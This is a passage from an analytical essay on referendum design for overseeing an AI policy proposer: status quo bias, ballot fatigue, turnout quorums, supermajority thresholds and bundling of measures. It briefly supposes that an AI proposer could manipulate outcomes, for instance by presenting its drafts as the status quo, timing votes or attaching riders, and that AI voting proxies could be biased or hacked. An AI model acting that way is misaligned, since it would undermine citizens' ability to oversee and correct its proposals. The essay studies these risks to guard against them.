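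*Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991) comes closer to a policy question. It reports a survey that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had a reliable supply, 60% ranked their existing service first. Among those with frequent power cuts and lower bills, 58% did. Fewer than 6% of either group preferred what the other had. But households with frequent cuts may have bought generators or gas cookers, which would make poor service less of a nuisance, so the bias is probably smaller than these figures imply.

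A constant bias toward the status quo would lower support in the first poll as much as in the last. The bias could explain the drift toward "No" only if it grew as the vote approached, perhaps because voters start to see an attractive idea as a specific change that could go wrong. The experiments provide little evidence on this because each participant chose only once.

### Not knowing who will gain

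*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) explains how voters can also have good reasons to refuse a reform that would benefit most of them.

Suppose a reform would give 60 out of 100 voters £500 each and cost the other 40 £400 each. The total gain is £30,000 and the total loss is £16,000. Suppose also that 45 voters know they will gain, while the other 55 know only that 15 of them will gain and 40 will lose. The 55 therefore stand to lose an average of about £155 each, because (15 × £500 − 40 × £400) ÷ 55 ≈ −£155. They vote "No", and the reform loses by 55 to 45.

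None of these voters is biased, afraid of risk or wrong about the facts. If a government had imposed the reform, everyone would have learned which group they were in, and 60 of the 100 would have voted to keep it. Fernandez and Rodrik had in mind cases such as trade reform in South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments opened the economy with little initial support and the policy later became popular. They also point out that voters can repeal a reform that turns out badly, but never learn who would have gained from one they rejected. Uncertainty about who will gain therefore favours the status quo.

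The winners could pay the losers £16,000 and still be £14,000 better off. If the 55 uncertain voters believed the payments would be made, they would vote "Yes". But once the reform was in place, the 60 winners would have the majority needed to end the payments, and a citizen veto would not stop them. The uncertain voters would therefore have reason to doubt the payments, just as a company may fear a tax rise once its factory is built.

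An AI system with good household data could tell each voter how the reform would affect them, and it would then pass by 60 to 40. Better forecasts would also lead voters to reject some good reforms. If 45 people would gain £1,000 each and 55 would lose £200 each, and nobody knew which group they were in, everyone could expect to gain £340 on average and would vote "Yes". Once they knew, 55 would vote "No" and the reform would fail.

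The example also suggests one way a campaign could shift opinion toward "No". Early on, voters hear that a reform is good for the country. Opponents then point out that some people will lose, which gives anyone who isn't sure of gaining a new reason for caution.

### Money

In *Financing direct democracy*, de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2011) find that spending for and against California ballot measures from 1976 to 2004 had strong effects in opposite directions. Researchers had long believed that spending against a measure worked better than spending for it, which the paper argues was a mistake about cause and effect. Supporters spend most when their measure is in trouble, so heavy spending in favour goes along with defeat without causing it. The study used a statistical method designed to remove this effect.

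If money works equally well for both sides, it causes a drift to "No" only where opponents have more of it or spend it later. That is plausible when a policy imposes large losses on a few and small gains on many, since the losers can organise more easily. An AI proposer that looked only for policies with large total gains would probably find many of this type. The proposer's own resources matter too. Governments and governing parties campaign in Swiss referendums, but American states restrict what their governments may do in ballot campaigns.

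### The defensive "No"

In Australia's 2023 referendum on an Indigenous advisory body, opponents campaigned with the slogan "If you don't know, vote no", and 60% of voters rejected the proposal. Political scientists call it a defensive "No" when voters reject a measure because they can't tell what it would do.

The most direct test comes from an exit poll on California's Proposition 7 in November 2008, which would have required utilities to get half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 voters in San Diego. They asked each voter whether utilities should use much more renewable energy even if electricity cost more, and later asked how the person had voted. Of those who favoured more renewable energy, 35.7% had voted against the measure, while only 12.5% of those opposed had voted for it.

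This is what a defensive "No" would produce, but the supporters of renewable energy may have disliked the measure itself. Several environmental groups, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, opposed it as badly drafted. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and two of their other results fit it. More educated and politically knowledgeable voters were more likely to vote "No", and voters who knew the measure's main provisions, or knew that the utilities opposed it, were no more likely to vote in line with their stated preferences than voters who knew neither. If ignorance had caused most of the inconsistent votes, the informed voters should have voted more consistently. However, only 2.4% of voters answered all three factual questions correctly, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

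In *Getting it Right or Playing it Safe?* (2010), Michael Binder looked for the same behaviour across 14 measures in California and Washington, in most cases by asking voters directly whether they had found a measure confusing. The share of confused voters ranged from 19% on a parental notification law for abortion to 56% on Proposition 7. After he allowed for party, policy preferences and other differences, confused voters were reliably more likely to vote "No" on only four measures: children's hospitals, casinos on tribal land, term limits and Proposition 7. On a ban on same-sex marriage, they were more likely to vote "Yes".

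Four out of 14 is more than chance would usually produce, so the defensive "No" probably exists. But party and policy preferences had much larger effects. The Proposition 7 result also comes from exit interviews in San Diego, so it is hardly independent confirmation of the study by Burnett and colleagues. Jarvis's results support the same conclusion as Binder's. The drop in support during a campaign barely correlated with a measure's length or reading difficulty. Having many questions on one ballot may have a separate effect.

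Some of the drift may come from voters learning. Petitpas and Sciarini, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns* (2025), used daily surveys of new respondents during campaigns on two California sports betting measures and two Swiss proposals, a minimum corporate tax and a climate law. As the campaigns went on, voters generally learned more about the arguments and their party's recommendations, and their votes fitted their own views better, though by amounts that varied between ballots. Californians rejected both betting measures by wide margins, while both Swiss proposals passed, so learning can go with either result.

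### The reversal test

A survey can help separate attachment to the status quo from good reasons for keeping it. In *The Reversal Test*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) propose asking people who think that raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. People who think both changes would be bad are claiming that the present level is about the best one available. If they can't explain why it should be, we have reason to suspect bias.

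Suppose a town library opens 40 hours a week. Voters refuse to pay £20 more tax per household to open it for 50 hours, and they also refuse to save £20 per household by cutting it to 30. They may have good reasons. An earlier vote may have set the hours at what most people wanted, or a change may be costly because staff would need new contracts. The first reason is much weaker if the hours were set during a budget crisis in the 1980s.

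Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose the library loses a grant that pays for ten of its hours, and voters approve the £20 tax to keep it open for 40 hours. A few years later the grant comes back. The town can drop the tax and stay at 40 hours, or keep the tax and open for 50. Voters who keep the tax are choosing what they refused at the start. Their view of the library can't explain both answers, unless circumstances have changed or the cost of making a change is large.

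A majority can contradict itself even though no voter does, as in Pettit's example of three voters, so the test has to be given to individuals. In the simplest version, researchers would tell half of a random sample that 40 hours is the present policy and 50 the proposal, and tell the other half the reverse. This would measure the bias directly, but it only works for policies whose present state most people don't know, or for imaginary towns. An AI system could run such surveys cheaply on many drafts, but a proposer could use the results to present its proposals as the status quo, so someone else should probably run them.

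### What the rejected measures would have done

Even a perfect explanation of the drift would not show how it affects outcomes. Suppose that support for two measures falls from 60% to 45%. One would have cut hospital waiting times, and the other would have wasted the money. The polls look the same for both, though only the first rejection was a mistake. A status quo bias blocks more good proposals and more harmful ones, and polls can't show which effect matters more. The studies of narrowly defeated school bonds and taxes are more informative because they follow what happened afterwards.

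Proposition 7 shows how hard that judgment can be for a single measure. In 2015, seven years after voters rejected it, California's legislature passed a law requiring half of the state's electricity to come from renewable sources by 2030. Solar panels had become far cheaper by then, and the new law left out the provisions that environmental groups had objected to in 2008, so its passage does not necessarily mean that voters had delayed a good policy.

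## Long ballots, skipped questions and limited attention

Proposition 7 shared California's November 2008 ballot with eleven other state measures, and all twelve came after the contests for president, Congress and the state legislature. If citizens had to vote on everything an AI system drafted, their ballots would be far longer. Voters who have made thirty decisions may judge the next one less carefully or leave it blank, which could add to the veto's outcome cost even if the proposals were just as good.

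### The same question at different depths

Propositions near the bottom of a ballot tend to do worse, but that alone doesn't show that their position is the cause. In California between 1958 and 2014, approval fell by about half a point with each step down the list. For most of that time, state law put the legislature's proposals above those that citizens had brought by petition. Voters approved 72% of the legislature's proposals and only 37% of the citizens'.

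San Diego County offers a better comparison. Candidates come before propositions on its ballots, and the number of candidate contests depends on where a voter lives. The same proposition may come 21st in a precinct that is electing a state senator and 20th in a neighbouring precinct that is not. District boundaries are unrelated to the merits of a proposition, so *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) treats a proposition's position on the ballot as nearly random. The paper found that voters who faced more decisions before a contest were more likely to abstain or to use a shortcut, such as choosing the status quo or the first candidate listed.

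Each position further down the ballot took about 0.12 points off the "Yes" vote. Nicholson (2011), in *The effects of choice context on decision-making*, used the county's returns from 1992 to 2006 to estimate that moving a proposition down ten places added 1.3 points to the "No" vote and 0.7 points to the share of voters who left it blank.

Such small effects matter because many votes are close. A proposition in 25th place on the ballot would lose about 2.9 percentage points compared with first place, enough to defeat one that would otherwise have won with 52%. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that, without choice fatigue, 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing, and abstentions would have been 8% lower, for example about 92 voters in 1,000 instead of 100.

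Fatigue defeats good and harmful proposals alike. Like any fixed rate of wrongful rejection, it therefore costs more as proposals improve.

### The Texas lottery

Matsusaka found that propositions near the top of the Texas ballot did no better than those near the bottom. He studied 240 constitutional amendments that the legislature proposed between 1986, when Texas began drawing lots to decide their order, and 2015. By his estimates, moving every one of them to first place would have changed at most one result. Politicians have long believed, however, that the top is the best place to be. In June 2012, allies of California's governor, Jerry Brown, persuaded the legislature to change the order of measures so that his tax increase would come first.

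California doesn't assign propositions their ballot positions by lottery, so Matsusaka compared the vote on 242 of them with the last Field Poll before each election. The pollsters asked about only some of the measures, often in a different order, so the answers should reflect opinion before the ballot's order could affect it. On average, support was six points lower in the vote than in the poll, but the drop was no larger for propositions far down the ballot.

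The number of propositions did seem to matter in both states. With each additional proposition, approval of every proposition on the ballot was about 0.4 points lower in Texas and 0.3 points lower in California.

These results can be consistent with San Diego's. Matsusaka compared positions within the block of propositions, whereas the San Diego ballots moved the whole block up or down. A precinct with an extra contest above the propositions also tends to have a longer ballot, so part of what Augenblick and Nicholson measured may be an effect of length. Voters might first decide the questions they care about and then vote "No" on the rest. A longer ballot would then lower approval at every position, and the order would hardly matter.

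Matsusaka's estimate for California is a loss of 0.07 points per position, but his data are consistent with anything from a loss of 0.31 to a gain of 0.17, so they also can't rule out an effect as small as San Diego's. Texas usually votes on its amendments in odd-numbered years, when there is no long list of candidates to tire voters first.

The lottery gives the firmest causal evidence, followed closely by the accident of district boundaries. The evidence on ballot length is weaker because nobody assigns length at random. A short ballot may contain only strong proposals, while a long one includes many marginal ones, which could explain why the estimated loss per extra proposition is two or three times San Diego's loss per extra contest. Voters may also find a proposition more tiring than a choice between two candidates. None of this evidence covers ballots as long as an AI proposer might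 cause. Californians faced 48 propositions in 1914, but few of the Texas measures came lower than 15th. Multiplying 0.12 points by several hundred positions would leave popular proposals with almost no support, which is hardly believable.

### Which questions voters skip

Political scientists use the term roll-off for when people turn out to vote but skip some of the questions. Swiss voters usually face two or three federal questions at a time, and they never faced more than nine between 1988 and 2016. *Voter turnout and selective abstention in concurrent votes* (Foellmi, Heim and Schmid, 2025) used surveys taken after those votes and found that voters left 4.1% of the questions blank.

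The surveys asked people how important each proposition was and whether they had found it hard to decide. Foellmi and his colleagues combined the answers into a measure of what a voter gains from taking part. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure lowered the chance of a blank vote by 3.3 percentage points, a much larger effect than ballot position had. The true rate of blank votes may be higher than 4.1%, because the people who answered the surveys were unusually interested in voting. About 70% of them said they had voted, while official turnout averaged between 41% and 47%, depending on the type of vote.

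They also found that turnout depended more on the questions' combined importance to the voter when there were two on the ballot, and more on the single most important question when there were five or six. Minor questions therefore gain voters by sharing a date with a major one, but some of those voters leave them blank.

Candidate elections show a similar pattern. California lists candidates in local contests by a randomly drawn alphabet, and *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025) uses 23,000 of these contests from 1996 to 2023 to measure the advantage of being listed first. It was about 1.5 points on average, but nearly nothing in races for mayor and up to four points in obscure races, such as those for public finance officers. Voters seem to give more attention to offices they think matter. A yes-or-no question has no candidate order, but the same habit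 would lead voters to scrutinise a technical regulation far less than a tax increase, even if the regulation could do more harm.

More options on a question also use up attention. PsyPost's *Too many choices at the ballot box* reports Spencer Goidel's study of Louisiana's primaries, in which more candidates led to more roll-off. In a survey experiment, *Less is more*, people who chose among many candidates learned less about them and made more mistakes than people who chose among a few. Offering citizens a long list of policies is therefore a less effective way to protect them from a proposer who cherry-picks.

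### Endorsements and other shortcuts

Voters who don't study a question may still vote well if they know who supports it. In 1988 Californians faced five rival measures on insurance reform. The political scientist Arthur Lupia interviewed voters as they left polling places in Los Angeles County. Those who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's preferred measure voted much like the best-informed voters.

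The exit poll on Proposition 7 found no such benefit from knowing that the utilities opposed it. An endorsement helps only if voters can tell what the endorser wants, and environmental groups and utilities both opposed the measure for different reasons. A consumer group that can study ten proposals a year also can't give reliable advice on five hundred, and if it uses an AI system to read them, its advice may repeat the system's mistakes.

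Candidates' job titles work in a similar way. Firoozi and Carney found that being listed first helped incumbents about three times as much as it helped other candidates, and helped educators running for school boards nearly twice as much as their rivals. They interpret this as a sign that voters read down the list until they reach someone who looks qualified. On a ballot of AI drafts, voters might likewise stop at the first draft with a label such as "approved by the audit office", and proposers would compete to get that label.

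### Minutes per question

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman (2026) expects a surge of proposals from citizens. Starting an initiative used to require lawyers to draft the text and an organisation to collect the signatures. He argues that language models can now draft the text in seconds, while other AI tools find likely signers and direct volunteers to them. The article has no data on the number of initiatives, so the surge is a forecast. But his point about drafting applies at least as strongly to a government that uses AI, since it doesn't need signatures.

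Suppose a voter will spend five hours a year on ballot questions, which is probably generous, and needs ten minutes per question to read a summary and the main arguments on each side.

| Questions a year | Time available for each | Share the voter can study for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 30 | 10 minutes | 100% |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 60% |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 30% |
| 500 | 36 seconds | 6% |

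If better summaries cut the time needed to two minutes per question, the voter could cover 150 of the 500 questions, which is still only 30%. Altman warns that AI summaries can leave people feeling informed when they have missed the trade-offs.

With 500 questions, the result of each would depend on what the 94% of voters who hadn't studied it did. If 80% of those who studied a proposal approved it and everyone else skipped it, it would pass with 80%. If everyone else voted and 55% of them chose "No" out of caution, it would fail with 47% approval. In this example, skipping does less harm than guessing. But Foellmi and his colleagues cite research finding that richer and older people skip less often, so widespread skipping would also shift decisions towards them. A few famous proposals would also get most of voters' attention, while hundreds would get almost none.

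### Ways to ration attention

Petition thresholds like Switzerland's limit the number of votes partly because signatures are expensive to collect, but Altman's argument implies that AI will make them cheaper. A government could respond by raising the threshold or limiting the number of questions. Mississippi allows at most five initiatives on a ballot, and Arkansas and Illinois let their legislatures put at most three constitutional amendments on one.

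Limiting the number of ballot questions weakens the veto, and how much depends on how well petitioners pick out the harmful proposals. Suppose 25 of 500 proposals a year are harmful, the annual ballot has room for ten questions, and voters reject 70% of the harmful proposals they see and 30% of the good ones. If petitioners chose perfectly, voters would stop seven of the 25 harmful proposals and no good ones. If petitioners chose at random, voters would on average stop about one harmful proposal every three years and reject nearly three good ones every year.

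Delegation lets a voter hand the decision to a party, an association or a trusted person, perhaps with the right to take it back on any question. A delegate who worked full time, about 1,700 hours a year, could spend more than three hours on each of 500 proposals. A few large delegates could also tell the proposer what changes would win their support, which millions of separate voters can't do. But they would be close to a second parliament, and just as exposed to lobbying.

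AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes giving each voter an AI system that learns their views, advises them and perhaps votes for them. It notes that printed voter guides often have several dense pages per question, which would make them useless for a ballot with hundreds of questions. The proxy would answer the questions where the voter's view was clear and ask the voter about the rest. If it asked about one question in ten, a voter with five hours to spend on 500 questions would have six minutes for each of the 50 they were asked about.

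AI Frontiers also lists the dangers, including proxies that misread their owners, favour the company that built them or get hacked. The effect on policy depends more on whether proxies err in the same direction than on how often they err. Suppose 55% of voters support a proposal. If proxies on both sides had a 10% chance of voting against their owners' wishes, the proposal would still pass with 54%. If only the supporters' proxies made that mistake, because one popular model was too cautious about that kind of policy, the proposal would fail with 49.5%. Lopsided errors are the greater concern because many voters would use the same few models.

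Panels drawn by lot use far less of the public's time. If five million voters each spend five hours a year on 500 proposals, they spend 25 million hours in total and 36 seconds each per proposal. If a separate panel of 300 people instead spent two eight-hour days on each proposal, the panels would use 2.4 million hours a year, and each member would give the proposal 16 hours. A citizen would serve about once in 33 years. The government would have to pay for the panels, and someone independent of the proposer would have to choose the experts who appear before them.

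Because chance can decide a close panel vote, the panels could settle only the clear cases and send the close ones to a national vote. If they sent 20 a year, the voter with five hours would have 15 minutes for each.

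## Turnout quorums and supermajority thresholds

If most people skip most of the questions on a long ballot, a small part of the electorate can decide whether a policy stands. Many countries guard against this with a turnout quorum, under which a result counts only if a minimum share of the electorate votes. An approval quorum instead requires the winning side's votes to reach a set share of the electorate. A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority of the votes cast, often 60% or two-thirds, regardless of turnout.

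Turnout quorums and supermajority thresholds both make change harder, so their effect on a citizen veto depends on what the vote would change. When citizens vote on whether to adopt a proposal, these rules protect the fallback policy, and more proposals fail, both harmful and good. If the vote is instead on whether to strike a policy down, the rules protect that policy, so citizens strike down fewer good policies by mistake but also fewer harmful ones.

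### When a "No" vote helps "Yes"

A turnout quorum also changes who votes. Suppose 100 people can vote on a measure and the quorum is 50. Forty are in favour, 15 are against, and the other 45 don't care enough to vote. If all 15 opponents vote, turnout is 55 and the measure passes by 40 to 15. If they stay at home, turnout is 40 and the measure fails.

A single opponent can cause the defeat of her own side. If 40 supporters and nine opponents have voted, turnout is 49, one short of the quorum, and the measure is failing. A tenth "No" vote meets the quorum, and the measure passes by 40 to 10. The same thing happens in a vote to strike down a policy, where the 15 opponents of the measure are the policy's supporters. A proposer who wanted to save a harmful policy could ask them not to vote.

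The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends against turnout quorums in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) because opponents can defeat a proposal by abstaining. In its example, 48% of electors favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% intend to abstain. If the 5% also stay away, turnout falls short of a 50% quorum and the proposal fails. The commission also warns that officials will be tempted to falsify the turnout figure.

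A quorum also weakens the secret ballot, because neighbours and employers can see who goes to the polling station. If nearly everyone who turns out votes "Yes", turning out reveals the vote. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, argue that this allows social and political pressure.

### Italy's repeal votes

Article 75 of the Italian constitution (quoted in full in Ricca 2026, *L'ora legale*) lets citizens repeal a law only if a majority of the electorate takes part and a majority of valid votes is in favour. Italians voted on repeal questions on ten occasions between 1997 and 2025. Turnout reached the quorum only in June 2011, when the questions included one on water companies' returns. In April 1999, 91.5% of valid votes were for changing the electoral system, but turnout was 49.6%, just over 200,000 people short of the quorum. The 21 million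 "Yes" voters made up 43% of the electorate.

In June 2025, Italian unions and opposition parties put five questions to a referendum. Four would have strengthened protections for workers, and one would have let foreigners apply for citizenship after five years in the country instead of ten. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and her allies encouraged their supporters to boycott the vote, according to TRT World's *Win for Meloni*, and she visited a polling station without casting a ballot. About 65% voted for the citizenship change and 86% to 88% for the others, but all five failed because turnout was just under 30%, below the quorum.

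The boycott was probably not the only cause. TRT World's *Italians vote on citizenship, job protections amid low turnout concerns* reported that polls in mid-May had found that only 46% of Italians knew what the questions were about. The vote also fell on the first weekend of the school holidays.

Italy's next national referendum, in March 2026, was on a constitutional reform of the judiciary. Constitutional referendums there have no quorum, so opponents could defeat the reform only by voting against it. About 59% of the electorate took part, which Swissinfo's *Italian voters spurn judiciary reform in referendum* calls unexpectedly high, and around 54% of voters rejected the reform. But the vote had also become a contest between the government and the opposition, which would have raised turnout under any rule. The constitutional referendum of 2020 also had no quorum, and its turnout was 51%.

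After the March vote, Ferro, in *Tre difetti e un rimedio per il quorum*, worked out what happens if half of a measure's opponents deliberately stay at home and the other half vote "No". If the people who care about the question make up 55% of the electorate, supporters need to be 82% of them for turnout to reach 50%. If they make up 75% or more, supporters need to be only a third of them for the measure to pass. For example, suppose 26 of 100 eligible voters are in favour and 50 are against. If 25 opponents vote, turnout is 51 and the measure passes by 26 to 25.

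A quorum can therefore let a minority change the law as well as block a change. Recent Italian results are much more likely to be examples of blocking, since turnout has fallen so far short of the quorum. Ferro would replace the turnout quorum with an approval quorum. A repeal would then need more "Yes" than "No" votes, and "Yes" votes from at least 25% of the electorate, so a "No" vote could never help a repeal pass. Under this rule, the 1999 measure would easily have passed. In 2025 the questions on workers' rights would have been close to the 25% threshold and the citizenship question would have fallen short, though opponents would presumably have turned out in larger numbers.

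### Campaigns under a quorum

Voters rarely coordinate a boycott without help from parties. Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, model two parties, one for a reform and one against it. Each decides how much to spend on getting its supporters to vote without knowing how many supporters it has. The reform's share of public support is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. More spending brings out more of a party's supporters, but with diminishing returns. The table shows results for an example in which winning is worth 4 units to either party.

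| Turnout quorum | Opponents' spending | Reformers' spending | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a quorum of 25%, the opposing party does better by spending nothing and hoping for a low turnout. The reform party gets about 62% of its supporters to vote, so it reaches the quorum whenever at least 41% of the public supports it. The reform then passes more often than it would without a quorum, sometimes even when the majority opposes it. With a quorum of 40%, the reform party has to spend more and needs support from about 57% of the public.

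Without a quorum, expected turnout would be 50%. A 40% quorum reduces it to 35%, which is below the quorum itself. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox. They calculate that a government that wants 40% turnout should set the quorum at only 12%, and that in general the quorum should be less than half the target.

Turnout falls to zero in the last row because nobody in the basic model votes unless a party persuades them to. Real electorates include people who vote out of habit or duty, so the effects should be weaker. But a local rule in Oregon produced much the same pattern. From 1997, local property tax measures could pass only if at least half of registered voters took part. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 such measures, of which 141 failed because of the quorum. Half of the 141 would have passed if just enough more people had voted "No" to meet the quorum. In 2008,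 Oregon voters dropped the rule for May and November elections.

The best-known estimate of how quorums affect turnout comes from Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*. They examined every referendum held from 1970 to 2007 in countries that were then European Union members, and found that a turnout quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. They found no such effect for approval quorums. Countries that adopt quorums may differ from others in ways that also affect turnout, so part of the gap may have other causes. *Why is participation low in referendums* reports that turnout in referendums, both in Latin America and worldwide, is well below turnout in elections for candidates. A quorum of half the electorate is therefore often close to the turnout a country could expect, and a fall of ten points would void many results.

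Laboratory experiments can hold other differences constant. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015) found that both kinds of quorum reduced participation, the turnout quorum by more. In *What are the best quorum rules* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019), 216 students in Heidelberg voted in groups of nine. The researchers paid them a little for voting, to stand in for a sense of duty. Voting also had a randomly varying cost, and members of the winning side earned a much larger sum. Under these conditions, only the turnout quorum made outright boycotts more common.

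The experiment also tested a rejection quorum, under which the side defending the existing policy wins if it gets enough votes, even if outvoted. The quorums were four voters for turnout, three for approval and four for rejection. Participants chose between neutral labels, so the results apply equally to a vote on striking down a policy. The next table shows how often the policy would fall.

| Members who want to strike the policy down | No quorum | Turnout quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
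|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 11% | 16% | 7% | 4% |
| 4 of 9 | 34% | 39% | 30% | 19% |
| 5 of 9 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 48% |
| 6 of 9 | 89% | 78% | 85% | 80% |

Suppose the majority in each group is right about the policy. When six members want to strike down a harmful policy, the turnout quorum lowers the chance of rejecting it from 89% to 78%. When three want to strike down a good policy, the turnout quorum raises the chance of rejecting it from 11% to 16%. An approval quorum lowers both chances by four points, so it makes the veto slightly weaker but no less accurate.

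These numbers are not forecasts for a country, because a single vote often decides the result among nine voters but almost never among ten million. Still, the direction of the effects agrees with the European data and with the reasoning about the tenth opponent.

### Majorities that lose

Non-voters don't affect the result under a supermajority rule, so opponents gain nothing by staying at home. But some measures fail with more than half of the vote. In November 2024, 57% of Florida's voters supported a constitutional amendment to protect abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb, and 56% supported one to legalise marijuana for adults. Both failed because the state requires 60% for an amendment, a rule its voters adopted in 2006 with less than 58% of the vote.

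A high bar sometimes only delays a change. A Florida amendment to allow medical marijuana failed in 2014 with 58% of the vote, and a revised version passed in 2016 with 71%. Patients waited two more years for a policy that a majority had already supported.

The usual argument for a supermajority is that a policy with only 51% support is more likely to be a mistake, or to hurt a large minority badly, than one with 65% support. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out a version of this argument in the 1960s. A higher threshold reduces each person's risk of being on the losing side of a harmful decision, but it also makes agreement harder to reach. They concluded that the best threshold depends on the kind of decision. Voters in a referendum can't bargain, so a higher threshold leads to more rejected proposals.

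California's school bonds suggest that this cost can be substantial. Since 2000 most of them have needed 55% of the vote, down from two-thirds, so a bond that narrowly fails usually has majority support. Boyson and Liu found that narrowly approved bonds raised test scores and home prices, which implies that the supermajority rule blocks some valuable spending that most voters want.

To see how a supermajority affects both kinds of error, suppose good proposals win 54% of the vote on average and harmful ones 46%, with results normally distributed around these averages and a standard deviation of eight points. A simple majority then gives roughly the error rates used earlier to estimate the value of a veto.

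| Rule | Good proposals wrongly rejected | Harmful proposals caught |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" needs 60% | 77% | 96% |
| "Yes" needs 55% | 55% | 87% |
| Simple majority | 31% | 69% |
| "No" needs 55% | 13% | 45% |
| "No" needs 60% | 4% | 23% |

Requiring 60% for "Yes" cuts the share of harmful proposals that pass from 31% to 4%, but it also blocks more than three-quarters of the good ones. If 60% of proposals are good, this is better than a simple majority only when the harm from a bad proposal is at least 2.6 times the benefit from a good one. If 90% are good, the harm has to be about 16 times the benefit. Requiring 60% for "No" is better than a simple majority when 90% of proposals are good and the harm is less than about five times the benefit.

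This fits Sah and Stiglitz's finding that approval should need fewer votes as the pool of projects improves. But the averages of 54% and 46% are invented, and voters who were better at telling good proposals from harmful ones would make fewer errors under every rule.

### Choosing a threshold for a veto

A citizen veto could take effect when "No" wins a simple majority, when "No" voters make up a minimum share of the electorate, or only when both conditions hold. The table uses a minimum of 20% of the electorate and shows what share of the votes cast must be "No" for the veto to take effect.

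| Turnout | Simple majority | Minimum share alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | More than 50% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 25% | More than 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | More than 50% | 50% | More than 50% |
| 60% | More than 50% | 33% | More than 50% |
| 80% | More than 50% | 25% | More than 50% |

Under a simple majority rule, a veto is binding at any turnout, so at a turnout of 15%, fewer than 8% of the electorate could strike down a policy that most people would have kept. If an AI proposed hundreds of policies a year, such turnouts would be common unless a petition requirement kept minor questions off the ballot.

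If a veto needs only a minimum share of the electorate, a large minority can block a policy even when more people vote to keep it. This gives some protection to people whom a popular policy would harm, though a tenth of the electorate would still fall short of a 20% minimum. It would raise the catch rate for policies that seriously harm a minority. But in a divided country, the supporters of one large party could block almost everything a government proposed.

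Together, the two conditions prevent a small organised group from striking down a policy when turnout is low, or a large minority from overruling a majority. Denmark's constitution has such a rule. A third of the members of parliament can send most kinds of bill to a referendum, and the bill falls only if a majority votes "No" and those votes amount to at least 30% of the electorate. Danish voters rejected four laws on land use under this rule in 1963. The rule also applies when a transfer of powers to an international body goes to a referendum, and the "No" vote on Maastricht in 1992 amounted to about 42% of the electorate.

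A high minimum can still defeat a clear majority. In 1939, 92% of Danish voters supported a new constitution, but they were 44.5% of the electorate and the rule at the time required 45%. The Venice Commission also advises against approval quorums, except for fundamental constitutional matters, and warns that a majority that loses this way will feel cheated. If a veto failed this way, the policy would stay in force even though most voters had rejected it.

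A lower minimum would reduce this risk, and a government could also tie the minimum to normal turnout. *Referendums in Europe*, a survey of legal rules, describes such a link in Latvia, where the quorum for a referendum is half the number of people who voted in the last parliamentary election. Latvia's rule is a turnout quorum and has the defects already described, but the same adjustment would work for a minimum share of "No" votes. *Ensuring a Representative Referendum Outcome* (Zwart, 2010) shows that in theory a quorum can be set so that the referendum result matches what the whole population wants, but concludes that the necessary assumptions are unrealistic. A government will therefore probably have to choose the number by judgment.

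The date of a veto vote matters as much as the minimum "No" vote required. A proposer who can schedule the vote for a holiday weekend can keep "No" below the minimum without persuading anyone. Holding veto votes on the same day as general elections would prevent this and raise turnout, but would make the ballot longer.

The threshold could also vary with how hard a policy is to undo. A government might let a parking rule stand unless "No" won 55% of the votes cast and 15% of the electorate, but require 60% "Yes" before it sold a national forest. Someone other than the proposer would have to classify each policy, since a proposer could avoid the 60% requirement by describing a sale as an experiment.

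## Packages, single-subject rules and item-by-item vetoes

A threshold sets how many votes will stop a policy, but someone also has to decide how much policy each vote covers. An AI system could send citizens its whole programme for the year as one proposal, or let them vote on each measure or even each clause. Even if citizens' opinions stay the same, this choice can change which policies take effect.

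### Two bargains that look the same

The table shows what four reforms are worth to three voters, who could also represent three groups of equal size. Each voter approves whatever leaves them better off.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform A | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Reform B | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 | Fails 1–2 |
| A and B together | +2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | Passes 2–1 |
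| Reform C | +2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | Fails 1–2 |
| Reform D | −1 | +2 | −3 | −2 | Fails 1–2 |
| C and D together | +1 | +1 | −6 | −4 | Passes 2–1 |

Packaging lets A and B pass, which are worth having, but it also lets C and D pass, which are not. The votes are identical in both cases, so counting ballots can't distinguish the good bargain from the bad one. The bargains differ in how much voter 3 loses, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't record.

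Political scientists call such a combination of minority proposals a logroll. A rider is an unpopular provision attached to a popular one. If a reform is worth 3 to every citizen, a proposer can attach a rider that makes every citizen worse off by 2, and the package will still pass unanimously. This is the take-it-or-leave-it power that Romer and Rosenthal described, and it grows with the number of provisions a proposer can put in one question.

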